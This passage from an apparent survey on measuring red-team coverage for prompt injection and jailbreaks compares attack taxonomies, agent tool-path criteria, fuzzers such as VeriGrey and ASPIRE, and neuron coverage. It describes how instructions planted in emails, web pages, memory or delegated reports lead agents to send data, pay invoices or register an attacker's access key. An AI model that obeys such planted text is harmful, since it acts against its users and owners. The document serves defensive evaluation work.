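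Coverage grows with the number of successes, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. In these samples, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, which cuts AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. The count also leaves out 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke and 5% of those that Climbing the Hill broke, because the language model that labelled the attacks refused to process some of them.

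AutoPI also has the advantage of writing its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. To check for circularity, Damianakis and Psounis measured how far apart the successful attacks were in the embeddings of two text encoders, which do not use the taxonomy. AutoPI's attacks were the most spread out in both encoders on scenarios that the ready-made attack did not break. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as spread out as AutoPI's in one encoder and more spread out in the other. There is therefore good evidence that AutoPI covers more of PIAtlas, but weaker evidence that its attacks are more varied in general.

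A label also shows only that an attack used a technique, not that the technique caused the success. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, PIMiner's successful attacks combined about five techniques each, and AutoPI's combined fewer than two. An attacker that puts many techniques into one text can be counted as covering all of them even if only one made the attack succeed. Removing each technique in turn and rerunning the attack would show which ones it needed, just as removing each modality shows whether a cross-modal test needs both parts.

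### Covered by attempt or covered by success

Damianakis and Psounis use "coverage" in two senses in the two papers. In PIAtlas, a benchmark covers a class if its attacks use that class, whether or not they work. In AutoPI, a technique counts only once an attack that uses it has succeeded. For a list of n techniques,

coverage by attempt = (techniques used in at least one attack) / n,

coverage by success = (techniques used in at least one successful attack) / n.

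The difference matters most for robust systems, which developers most want to certify. A perfectly robust system scores zero on coverage by success, however much the team attacks it. AutoPI's results on Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model than Qwen3.6-35B, come close to this. AutoPI stops early when it succeeds, so it made more attempts per scenario against Haiku (about 459) than against Qwen (323). But its successful attacks covered only nine techniques against Haiku, compared with 31 of 34 against Qwen. The Haiku test had only 97 scenarios and a stricter labelling rule, which could also have lowered coverage, but AutoPI broke just six of those scenarios, and six successes could hardly contain 31 techniques.

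Such small numbers also make the comparison between attackers unreliable. AutoPI covered five classes on Haiku, while its rivals covered four, two and one. Its coverage was therefore 25% to 400% higher, but each attacker broke only four to six scenarios.

As a stopping rule, coverage by success violates Weyuker's axiom that every program must have an adequate test set. If a team may stop only when half the techniques have succeeded, it can never stop testing a system that resists them all. Coverage by success does satisfy monotonicity, because further attacks can never lower it.

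Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Jailbreak-Zero* that a high score on their success-based measure may mean a better red team or a less safe model. Holding either the red team or the model fixed removes the ambiguity. Coverage by success is a fair way to compare red teams that attack the same system with the same resources, as in the AutoPI table. A developer can instead keep the attacks fixed and change the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

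A release decision normally involves one team and one system, so no comparison holds one fixed while the other varies. If the office assistant's red team reports that two of 34 techniques succeeded, the other 32 may lack a success because the assistant resists them, because the team carried them out badly, or because the team never tried them. AutoPI, for example, tries most obfuscation techniques late and stops at the first success, so it leaves them untried in many scenarios.

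Coverage by attempt rules out only this last explanation, and a team can reach 100% with 34 weak attacks, one for each technique. The team therefore also has to report evidence of effort for each technique, such as the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapted after failures, and whether the same attacker has made the technique work elsewhere. AutoPI had succeeded with 31 techniques against Qwen, so the failure of those techniques against Haiku is informative. It had never succeeded on AgentDojo with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal, although other attackers had succeeded against Qwen with all three. For those three techniques, failure against Haiku could equally be due to weak attacks.

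For a release, the team should also let each technique use its full allowance of attempts instead of ending a scenario at the first successful attack. This takes more testing, but when a technique has no recorded success, readers can see how many times it was tried.

### Policies and grids as alternative lists

A list of techniques covers the ways an attack can work, whereas other lists cover the harm it does. Hu and colleagues start from the 14 categories of unsafe content in Llama Guard, a taxonomy and filter from Meta, and cross them with eight languages to get 112 cells. For each cell, an attacking model generates 10,000 prompts. The cell counts as covered if more than 1,000 of them are successful and sufficiently different from one another:

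coverage = (number of cells with x > 1,000) / 112,

where x is the number of distinct successful prompts in the cell.

Because of the threshold, this metric measures how easily large numbers of successful prompts can be found for a model. A model with 900 distinct successful prompts in every cell would have 100,800 known jailbreaks and a coverage of zero. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want a much lower threshold, and would probably want to know about the first success.

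This list also doesn't measure breadth of technique, because a red team can cover all 112 cells by repeating one effective technique for every policy in every language. Hu and colleagues report that pushing for higher coverage can make a red team rely on a few strategies and topics.

A grid can include both harms and attack methods. *AUTOREDCLAW* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds one for OpenClaw-style assistants, which keep their instructions, memory and skills in files between tasks. It crosses nine risks, such as stolen credentials, with twelve attack strategies, which gives 108 pairings. Each attack also involves one of two stages (poisoning a file, or exploiting one that is already poisoned) and one of five kinds of file, which brings the total to 1,080 combinations.

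Li and colleagues found that an unguided generator tends to produce the same few familiar pairings. Their system therefore counts the examples of each pairing and steers new attacks towards those with few. Coverage also worked best for ordinary software when it guided the choice of the next test.

The finished benchmark includes every risk, strategy and kind of file, but its 330 cases can cover at most 31% of the 1,080 full combinations. A team can also pad a grid by taking one working strategy, changing only the attacker's goal, and filling nine cells with what is really the same attack. Reporting how many strategies and risks have been covered, alongside the number of cells, makes this padding visible.

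The coverage figure for a plain list also depends on the level of detail. In Climbing the Hill, the same set of successful attacks covered all six PIAtlas classes, 62% of techniques and 29% of sub-techniques. A team that chooses the level after seeing its results can pick the one that makes its coverage look best.

### Entropy and distance

Coverage counts a technique once, whether it accounts for one success or a thousand. Entropy also takes account of balance. If pᵢ is the share of successes that use technique i, and each success uses one technique, the entropy is

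H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and e^H can be read as an effective number of techniques. Suppose a campaign has 100 successes, 97 with one technique and one each with three others. It covers four techniques, but its effective number is only about 1.2. Four techniques with 25 successes each would give exactly 4.

A team can raise this score by deleting evidence. If it deletes 96 of the 97 successes with the dominant technique, the effective number rises from 1.2 to 4, although almost no evidence remains. Entropy therefore fails monotonicity. It is useful for spotting an overused technique in a training set, but teams should not use it to decide when to stop testing.

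Distance measures do not require a list of techniques. An encoder turns each attack into a vector, and the team reports the average distance between attacks. The Vendi score, which Damianakis and Psounis also use, applies the entropy formula to the similarities between attacks. Hu and colleagues instead group successful prompts by topic and count the groups.

These measures all reward changes that don't alter the attack technique. Automated attackers trained to be diverse have inflated their scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant openings, according to work cited by Damianakis and Psounis. An attacker can also raise a topic count by using one technique to ask about a hundred subjects.

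PIAtlas directly tests how well distance tracks technique. Damianakis and Psounis grouped the benchmark templates using an encoder instructed to represent how each text was built. Within a benchmark, templates with the same techniques shared a group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Despite its instructions, the encoder still responded heavily to each benchmark's wording, so two red teams with different writing styles could look diverse while using the same techniques.

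Comparing the sets of techniques directly is less sensitive to wording. The Jaccard distance between two attacks is the fraction of their combined techniques that appear in only one of them. It averaged 0.75 for AutoPI's successful attacks and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill's. But two attacks with one technique each score either 0 or 1, while attacks with more techniques usually share at least one, so part of AutoPI's advantage comes from writing simpler attacks.

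### Does a taxonomy only record past attacks?

Critics can object that a list of techniques covers only known attacks, while the dangerous one is new. Damianakis and Psounis reply that they derived their six classes from the decisions a model makes rather than from examples of attacks. They then checked the classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these categories, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as an attack's delivery or goal. None required a seventh class. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic, and treat the claim that the classes are complete as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute.

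The 44 schemes also record past attacks, which weakens the check. The labelling rules also make it hard to notice an attack that doesn't fit the existing classes. Any injection that matches no other class goes into instruction manipulation, since every injection gives an instruction, so an attack that works in an unfamiliar way could be labelled as a plain command.

The rules for adding a class also create a delay. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and it must not be describable as a technique of an existing class. It must also have appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and a distinct kind of defence must target it. These rules are sensible for keeping a taxonomy tidy, but they mean that the attack a red team would most like to find, a new one with no known defence, cannot yet count as a class of its own.

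The list is still useful despite this objection, because old attacks still work. Together, the successful attacks by AutoPI and its three rivals against Qwen3.6-35B used all 34 techniques. A developer whose system fails against known techniques already has weaknesses to fix. But a coverage figure should include the date and version of its list, since 31 of 34 techniques becomes 31 of 40 once researchers add six more.

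A team can also look for gaps in the taxonomy by reserving part of the campaign for attackers who have not seen it and letting the people who label the results choose "none of these". A growing number of attacks with that label would be a sign that the taxonomy is out of date.

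## Coverage of tools, call sequences and conversation forms

A campaign could use all 34 techniques in PIAtlas and still aim every attack at the office assistant's email tool. Technique coverage describes how attackers build their instructions, but the harm an agent can do also depends on which tools it calls, in what order, and what it remembers afterwards. Criteria for agents are based on counts of what was tested, ranging from the tools on a short list to every state the agent can be in.

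### From tools to paths

The weakest criterion requires only that the agent call each tool at least once during testing, even in a harmless test. A stricter criterion counts only action tools, and only calls that an attack caused. A still stricter one counts paths, where a path joins an entry point to an action tool. The office assistant has three entry points and four action tools, so it has 12 paths.

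Suppose a team plants one instruction in a chat message, one in an email and one on a web page, and each instruction gets the assistant to send an email. During these tests, the assistant uses all four of its reading tools.

| Criterion | What the tests covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool called | four reading tools and "send email" | 5/8 |
| Each action tool reached by an attack | "send email" | 1/4 |
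| Each path from an entry point to an action | three paths to "send email" | 3/12 |

Tool coverage looks fairly good because reading tools are easy to trigger. Three more successful attacks, all planted in emails and each reaching a different action tool, would raise the first two scores to 100% but path coverage only to 6/12. The team would still not know whether an attack planted in a web page can make the agent pay an invoice.

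Path coverage subsumes action-tool coverage but not plain tool coverage, because attacks can follow all 12 paths without the assistant using some of its reading tools.

There are far more possible call sequences than tools. Eight tools give 512 possible sequences of three calls and more than 10³⁶ sequences of forty. A team can instead count only pairs of successive calls, of which there are 64. Even covering every sequence would not subsume path coverage. If a log shows that the assistant read an email, opened a web page and paid an invoice, it doesn't show whether the email or the web page contained the instruction to pay, so the team has to record that separately.

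Two runs with identical calls can also leave the agent in different states. For example, the assistant's memory may contain an attacker's rule about invoices after only one of them. Testers can't list every state, because memory and conversation history can hold any text. Instead, they group states into abstract states by a few relevant facts, such as whether the memory has changed and whether the user has approved a payment. Even ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 abstract states.

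### AgentAssay's formulas

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) expresses several of these ideas as formulas. It is a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, so its measures cover ordinary use rather than attacks.

| Coverage | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | tools called / tools available | how the agent used the tool, and whether an attack caused the call |
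| Path | distinct paths observed / estimated number of possible paths | the arguments of each call, and where the instruction came from |
| State | 1 − e^(−n/λ), for n distinct abstract states observed | which states are missing |
| Boundary | parameter limits tested / all parameter limits | harmful values between the limits |

A "path" in this table is the whole sequence of actions and tools in a run, so it corresponds to a call sequence, not to one of the assistant's 12 paths. The number of possible paths is usually unknown. AgentAssay either counts the routes through the agent's workflow up to a maximum length or estimates the total from how many paths appeared only once or twice (the Chao1 estimator). A newly found path can raise that estimate proportionally more than it raises the count of observed paths. An extra test can therefore lower path coverage, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, which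 violates Weyuker's monotonicity axiom.

State coverage depends on λ, the number of abstract states the team expects for that kind of agent. If a team observes 50 states and sets λ at 50, its coverage is 63%. If it sets λ at 25, the same tests give 86%. The score also rises towards 100% as the team finds new states, no matter how many important ones are still missing.

Boundary coverage adapts a rule from software testing, that programs often fail at the extremes of their inputs. If the invoice tool accepts amounts from €0.01 to €10,000, tests at both ends cover that parameter. An attacker would more likely request an ordinary amount, such as €480, to the wrong account. Boundary coverage helps little with the account number, the argument that matters most, because account numbers have no natural minimum or maximum.

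AgentAssay's fifth measure is the share of supported language models that the team has tested. The overall score is the geometric mean of all five measures, which Bhardwaj chose because it penalises imbalance. The penalty is mild unless a measure is close to zero. A team that scores nearly 100% on the other four but has tested only one of five supported models still gets about 72% overall.

Bhardwaj also proposes that higher coverage is associated with finding more faults. The experiment offered in support, 5,250 runs on five models, reports token use, cost and response time, but does not report any relationship between coverage and faults found.

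### Call sequences as a guide to the next attack

Fuzzing tests software by running it on large numbers of altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer tracks which branches of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new branch, and makes further variants of it. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, March 2026) adapted this method to prompt injection, using sequences of tool calls in place of code branches.

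They argue that branches are a poor guide because the model, not the surrounding code, determines what an agent does. Their example is Gemini CLI, which runs the same code whether the model requests to read a file or change one. A fuzzer that tracked only branches could not distinguish the two.

VeriGrey plants an instruction in content that the agent will read, gives the agent an ordinary user task, and logs the tool calls. If the attack achieves the attacker's goal, VeriGrey saves it. If the attack fails but produces a new sequence of calls, for instance when the agent opens the right file but doesn't send it anywhere, VeriGrey keeps it as a starting point for variants. A language model writes the variants, linking the attacker's request to the user's task. VeriGrey makes more variants of attacks that led to a new tool, a new pair of successive calls or a new sequence.

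Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with at most 100 runs per task. They compared it with a black-box tester, whose only feedback is whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the average share of the attacker's goals that each method achieved at least once.

| Agent's model | Black-box tester | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
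| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

Coverage feedback accounts for only part of this gain, because the black-box tester also did not link the attacker's request to the user's task. With GPT-4.1, removing the feedback lowered VeriGrey's success rate by 11 percentage points, to 59.6%, and removing the linking lowered it by almost 27, to 44.0%. For the goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, however, the feedback doubled the success rate, from 21.6% to 43.3%. Hard goals usually take more steps, so the call log records more partial progress.

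The results support using call sequences to choose the next attack, but they don't show how much of the agent's behaviour a finished campaign has covered, because VeriGrey never compares the sequences it records with the total possible. Its log also includes each call's arguments, so the same payment with a different amount can count as a new sequence. Without the arguments, though, a payment to the landlord and one to the attacker would look identical.

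### Measuring variety in tool use

A team that cannot list every sequence can still measure how varied its runs were. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such measures for simulated customers who test shopping and education agents. Its tests looked for poor service rather than security failures, but a red team could calculate the same measures from its own logs.

The simplest measure is the entropy of tool use, calculated from each tool's share of the calls and divided by ln N, its maximum for N tools. The score is 0 when the agent uses only one tool and 1 when it uses all of them equally. An office assistant with eight tools scores 2/3 if it divides its calls evenly among the four reading tools, even though it never calls an action tool.

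Transition entropy applies the same formula to the calls that follow each tool, then averages the results over the tools that had a successor. Tests that cover few pairs of tools can therefore score highly. Suppose a team records eight runs of two calls each. Every run starts with a mailbox search, and the second call uses a different one of the eight tools each time. Only the mailbox search has successors, and they are spread evenly over all eight tools, so the score is 1, although the team has seen only eight of the 64 possible pairs.

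Trajectory distance compares two runs with the same user goal. It is the number of calls inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into the other, divided by the length of the longer run. Calls with different arguments count as different calls, so two runs that read different emails and pay different false invoices score the maximum of 1, even if the attack was the same.

### Entry points are easier to cover than actions

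*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), an automated red-teaming system, keeps a map of the paths through an agent. The nodes of this "behaviour graph" are the places where an attacker could plant text, the tools that read from those places, the agent's planning step, the action tools and any lasting changes. Each link has a status based on the tests so far, such as untested, supported or blocked.

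In one example, an instruction planted in a calendar reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an email in two of them. A confirmation step blocked another route, and no test had yet covered the branch leading to the agent's memory. Reporting only a 50% success rate would have hidden these differences.

Two language-model "experts" use the graph to propose tests. One explores parts of the graph that have produced no confirmed failure, while the other exploits promising routes by repairing near misses and repeating successes elsewhere. The table shows ASPIRE's coverage by success on two benchmarks, for agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash.

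| Items | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Places to plant an attack | 13/13 (100%) | 14/14 (100%) |
| Reading tools | 37/37 (100%) | 23/24 (95.8%) |
| Action tools | 25/27 (92.6%) | 27/63 (42.9%) |

A team that reported only the first two rows would appear to have finished testing on both benchmarks. On AgentDyn, 36 action tools had no successful attack. In its shopping environment, ASPIRE reached only seven of 23, which He, Mitra and colleagues attribute to the many steps that must come before a sensitive action there. That is plausible, but, as with techniques, some of these tools may have resisted attack.

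The measure also varies with the path the search happens to take. When He, Mitra and colleagues added Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text for the model, the search reached more action tools across the two benchmarks (58, up from 52) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (89, down from 96). Either the defence made some tools easier to attack, or the search happened to take a different path.

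A "distinct vulnerability" is a combination of consequence, injection method and planting place that succeeded at least once. Running the two experts separately shows how far the number of distinct vulnerabilities can diverge from the success rate.

| Search | Distinct vulnerabilities | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Explore only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

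Of the two single searches, the one with the higher success rate found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. The combined search had the highest success rate and found the most vulnerabilities, though some of its advantage may come from extra tests, since each expert can propose up to eight per round.

He, Mitra and colleagues also ran VeriGrey against the same agent, and at most 0.7% of its attacks succeeded. That figure is a share of all tests, whereas VeriGrey's own results count goals achieved at least once in up to 100 runs. ASPIRE also had more freedom because it wrote the user's request as well as the attack, while VeriGrey had to use the benchmark's fixed tasks. ASPIRE's successes therefore depend on users making similar requests.

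A list of places can be too coarse for the entry side. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of a source with the tool that reads it as a separate route. If two of the office assistant's reading tools can open the mailbox, email counts as two routes, and the 12 paths become 16.

PI-Hunter looks for instructions already hidden in an agent's sources by sending ordinary requests that might bring them out. In one comparison, general requests exposed 19% of the compromised sources, while requests written for each source exposed 48%. Once PI-Hunter finds a route, it temporarily blocks it so that the search has to go elsewhere. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-mini, PI-Hunter scored 0.69 on an entropy-based measure of the variety of sources found, compared with 0.18 for an agent searching freely. That comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the blocking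 contributed.

### The code around the model

Branch coverage is still useful for testing agents, because many of the safeguards are in the code around the model. This code, called the harness, interprets the model's requests, checks permissions and manages memory.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how well developers test the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. They concentrated on code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of this code's lines and 41% of its branches, and detected 34% of the faults planted in it. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model and its tools.

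Xiong and colleagues then examined 700 decision points in this code. The tests exercised every outcome of 26% of these points and never reached half of them. Decisions about tool calls were fully covered most often, at 38%, probably because tool calls have a fixed format that tests can easily imitate. The tests exercised every outcome for 15 of the 30 policy checks in the sample.

The figures come from developers' tests of normal operation, so they don't measure how thoroughly anyone had attacked the agents, but a red team can use them to decide where to look. For example, a permission check that has only approved requests in testing may not refuse one correctly. Xiong and colleagues generated tests for the neglected code and found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

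### Testing the defence without the agent

Some agents have a separate defence that approves or blocks each tool call. Attacking the whole agent can leave this defence untested, because if the model ignores a planted instruction, the defence never receives the attacker's call. In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore send tool calls directly to the defence without running the agent.

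In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes the amount of one standing order. Following an instruction planted in the notice would send a different standing order to the attacker's account, using the same tool with different arguments. Ajar replays the correct solution up to a chosen step and then presents the defence with both calls, along with others that the task doesn't need. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

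Answers are scored by harm. An unneeded call that only reads or drafts has a weight of 1, an irreversible one that affects money or other people has a weight of 27, and those in between have weights of 3 or 9.

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls offered

If a defence for the office assistant blocks nine unneeded reads but allows one unneeded payment, it is wrong in 10% of cases, but its leakage is 27/36, or 75%. A defence that blocks everything has no leakage, so Sharma and colleagues also report the share of necessary calls that a defence allows.

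An allowlist of the tool names each task needs had a leakage of 0.355. It blocked every unnecessary tool, so all the leakage came from harmful arguments to permitted tools. An allowlist that also fixed the arguments had a leakage of 0.002. Calling each action tool once, with one set of arguments, is therefore a weak test of a defence.

Sharma and colleagues tested five real defences. Two of them, Progent and AC4A, had leakages of 0.103 and 0.111, but the agents they protected completed 87.6% and 50.5% of ordinary tasks. The difference in leakage is too small to be reliable, since AC4A's own score ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 over three identical runs. The gap in completed tasks is much larger and shows that defences with similar leakage can differ widely in how much they interfere with ordinary tasks.

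When a call arrives during the task can matter too. Progent revises its rules as tool results come in. Its leakage was 0.103 when each distinct call counted once, at the earliest step where Ajar offered it, but 0.034 when every step counted. It also allowed 16 legitimate calls at one step and refused them at another. A tool-coverage score would not show either effect.

Ajar can test calls that no attack has reached, such as those to the office assistant's other three action tools, but it can't show whether an attacker could get the agent to request them. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels for whether a task needs a call, and the other labels depend on Ajar's rules.

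### Several turns, memory and delegation

Testing each of the office assistant's 12 paths in all three conversation forms gives 36 items. "Several turns" is a loose category because a two-turn test would cover it. The team can be more precise by recording the turn in which the attacker's text arrived and the turn in which the action followed. A conversation of up to five turns has 15 such combinations, including those where both happen in the same turn.

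An attack carried over in memory succeeds only if the assistant stores the attacker's instruction and then acts on it in a later conversation. A test that stops once the instruction is stored covers a path to "write to memory" but not the delayed effect. Covering every combination of three entry points and four possible later actions takes at least 12 two-conversation tests. The user's request in the second conversation also matters, because a planted rule about invoices may do nothing until someone mentions an invoice.

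VeriGrey's study covered only single sessions, so it provides no evidence about attacks with lasting effects. ASPIRE found several, including one in which the agent registered an attacker's access key on GitHub as part of what looked like a routine set-up. This gave the attacker continuing access to private repositories. Clearing the agent's memory would not have removed that access, so a team also has to check for changes in outside systems.

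Delegation adds another kind of path. Suppose the office assistant asks a second agent to research a supplier, and that agent reads a web page with a planted instruction. If the second agent's report includes the instruction, the assistant receives it as a message from another agent rather than as web content, so it may bypass a filter on web pages. Counting direct and delegated paths separately doubles the total from 12 to 24.

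Evidence on delegation is thin. Xiong and colleagues examined a sample of decisions and found that those controlling the agent's overall workflow were the least tested, with 63% never reached and 14% fully covered. Code that hands work to other agents would normally belong to this group. He, Mitra and colleagues also tested agents that separate planning from execution. ASPIRE succeeded against them about as often as against ordinary agents on AgentDojo (54.1% against 52.4%) and more often on AgentDyn (44.6% against 37.8%). This separation did not stop the attacks, but a planner and an executor inside one agent are only a rough model of separate agents with their own permissions.

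### Pasted text and tool output

The same words can affect a model differently depending on how they reach it. Anthropic tells developers that Claude models treat the content of tool results as untrusted and may ignore instructions there or flag them as an attack, so developers should put their own instructions in a user message. A user who pastes in an email puts its text in a user message, where Claude expects instructions, rather than in a tool result.

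Training can widen this difference. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for refusing them. In the case that Damianakis and Psounis cite, training on tool results made early versions of a model more vulnerable to injections in pasted text, perhaps because the model had learned to rely on the channel an instruction came through instead of judging whether the user wanted it carried out.

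A combined success rate can hide such a change. Suppose a team runs equal numbers of attacks through tool results and pasted text, and each type succeeds 10% of the time. After new training, the rate is 2% for tool results and 18% for pasted text. The average is still 10%, and a team that tested only tool results would report an 80% drop in successful attacks.

For the office assistant, "chat message" should therefore become two entry points, one for what users write and one for what they paste. This raises the number of paths from 12 to 16 and the number of items across the three conversation forms from 36 to 48. After any training aimed at one channel, the team needs to rerun the same attacks through the others.

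## Neuron coverage

The office assistant's tools and entry points are easy to list, but covering them doesn't show how much of the model itself a campaign has exercised. Neuron coverage is a measure of that. A neural network consists of neurons, small units that each combine the numbers they receive into one output number, called an activation. A neuron counts as covered once at least one test has pushed its activation above a chosen threshold. For a test set T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

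neuron coverage = |{n in N : aₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the network's version of statement coverage.

Take a network with three neurons in one layer and a test set of two prompts.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
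| Prompt 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the prompts cover A and B, so coverage is 2/3. A threshold of 0.25 would raise coverage to 3/3, and 0.8 would lower it to 1/3. Statement coverage has no threshold, because a statement either runs or doesn't.

### DeepXplore and DeepGauge

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage. In each of the 15 networks tested, ten random inputs ran every line of code but activated less than 34% of the neurons. The DeepXplore tool alters inputs until networks trained for the same task disagree, and it favours changes that activate uncovered neurons. It found thousands of disagreements, including one in which a driving network turned towards a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

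Some of Pei and colleagues' results cast doubt on neuron coverage as a stopping rule. An ordinary set of test files covered every neuron in three detectors of malicious PDFs, yet for each detector their tool found between 789 and 1,253 inputs on which it disagreed with the others. In three runs on handwritten digits, favouring uncovered neurons also reduced the number of disagreements found, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that the disagreements found this way were more varied, and that many disagreements can share one cause. But they measured variety by how much the pixels had changed, not by how many different causes the disagreements had.

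A year later, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer measures. Several use each neuron's range of activations on the training data. The scores below assume that this range was 0 to 1 for all three neurons in the example.

| Measure | Items to cover | Score for the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | k equal sections of each neuron's range | 6/12 with k = 4 |
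| Boundary coverage | a value above the range and a value below it, for each neuron | 0/6 |
| Strong activation coverage | a value above the range, for each neuron | 0/3 |
| Top-k coverage | each neuron's appearance among the k most active in its layer | 1/3 with k = 1 |
| Top-k patterns | distinct combinations of top neurons across the layers | 1 pattern, with no fixed total |

Surprise adequacy, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2019, scores a single input by how unusual its activations are compared with those from the training data. One version estimates how likely the input's activations are, and another uses their distance from training activations. If the closest training example gave activations of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, prompt 2 would be at a distance of 0.4, because only neuron B's activation differs.

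Ma and colleagues tested their measures by supplementing ordinary test sets with images altered to cause errors. On a small digit classifier, adding images from one attack raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. However, it also doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000 images. Without a comparison set of 20,000 ordinary images, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the errors and how much from the larger set.

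In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with higher coverage were harder to fool. They trained 25 image classifiers, retrained each once for each of three attacks using images from that attack, and compared eight coverage measures with two robustness measures across the resulting 100 networks. They found limited correlation and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. Zenan Li, Harel-Canada, Shenao Yan and their colleagues published other studies critical of neuron coverage in 2019 and 2020.

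### Jailbreak prompts

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied five coverage measures to four open models, from OPT-125M to Gemma-2-27B. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added 500 paraphrases of those prompts, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 jailbreak prompts. They argued that a good measure should barely rise with paraphrases, rise sharply with jailbreaks, and behave similarly on every model. The table gives the average relative increase in coverage for the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

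| Measure | Paraphrases | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of layer outputs | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| Covariance of activations | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Top-k patterns failed because almost every prompt created a new pattern. On Llama-2, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns and 500 paraphrases added another 495, so the measure was little more than a count of prompts. Jailbreaks raised the covariance measure substantially on average, but the increase ranged from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on OPT-125M. Zhou and colleagues therefore preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage.

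The larger number of prompts doesn't explain the whole increase. Replacing 500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, while keeping the total at 1,500, still raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 10.7%. In the MLP layers, the other main type, coverage fell by 0.5%.

The increase may have nothing to do with the model's safety failing. These figures describe the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it has produced any answer, so a given jailbreak prompt produces the same neuron coverage whether the model refuses or complies. The largest increase in the attention layers, 24.1%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreak prompts may play a part, but they did not test harmless requests in the same templates.

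They also trained a classifier to recognise jailbreak prompts from the number of active neurons in each layer. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% across three models. On Pythia-12B, however, it flagged 18% of harmless questions from an unfamiliar source as jailbreaks, compared with 5% of those from the source used in training, so it may partly be detecting unfamiliar text.

In a small trial on Llama-2, Zhou and colleagues used coverage to choose which jailbreak prompts to develop further. In the fifth round, this produced 32 successful prompts, compared with 12 for random choice.

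### Four questions about language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether coverage responds to errors, reflects the variety of a test set, reflects the balance of categories, and helps testers find errors. They evaluated seven measures, mainly on BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. The models performed four classification tasks, such as sorting news stories, and two generation tasks, translation and summarising.

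Ren and colleagues found that texts a model got wrong raised coverage by almost the same amount as texts it got right. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made small changes to the spelling or wording. From the changed texts, they built two sets of equal size, one that the model misclassified and one that it still classified correctly. In models of Llama-2's type, adding the misclassified set raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points, and adding the other set raised it by 21.6. The average difference across all measures and types of model was only about 0.3 points, although many of the individual differences were statistically significant.

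Coverage was much better at reflecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts, and coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 44 of 55 cases. Six of the 11 exceptions involved covariance measures. The basic covariance measure can fall when testers add texts, so it violates Weyuker's monotonicity axiom.

In 30 of 33 cases, coverage was higher for a set drawn from two categories than for an equally large set drawn from one, as expected.

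To see whether coverage helps testers find errors, Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts with each of five methods. The guided methods kept a text for further changes if it increased coverage.

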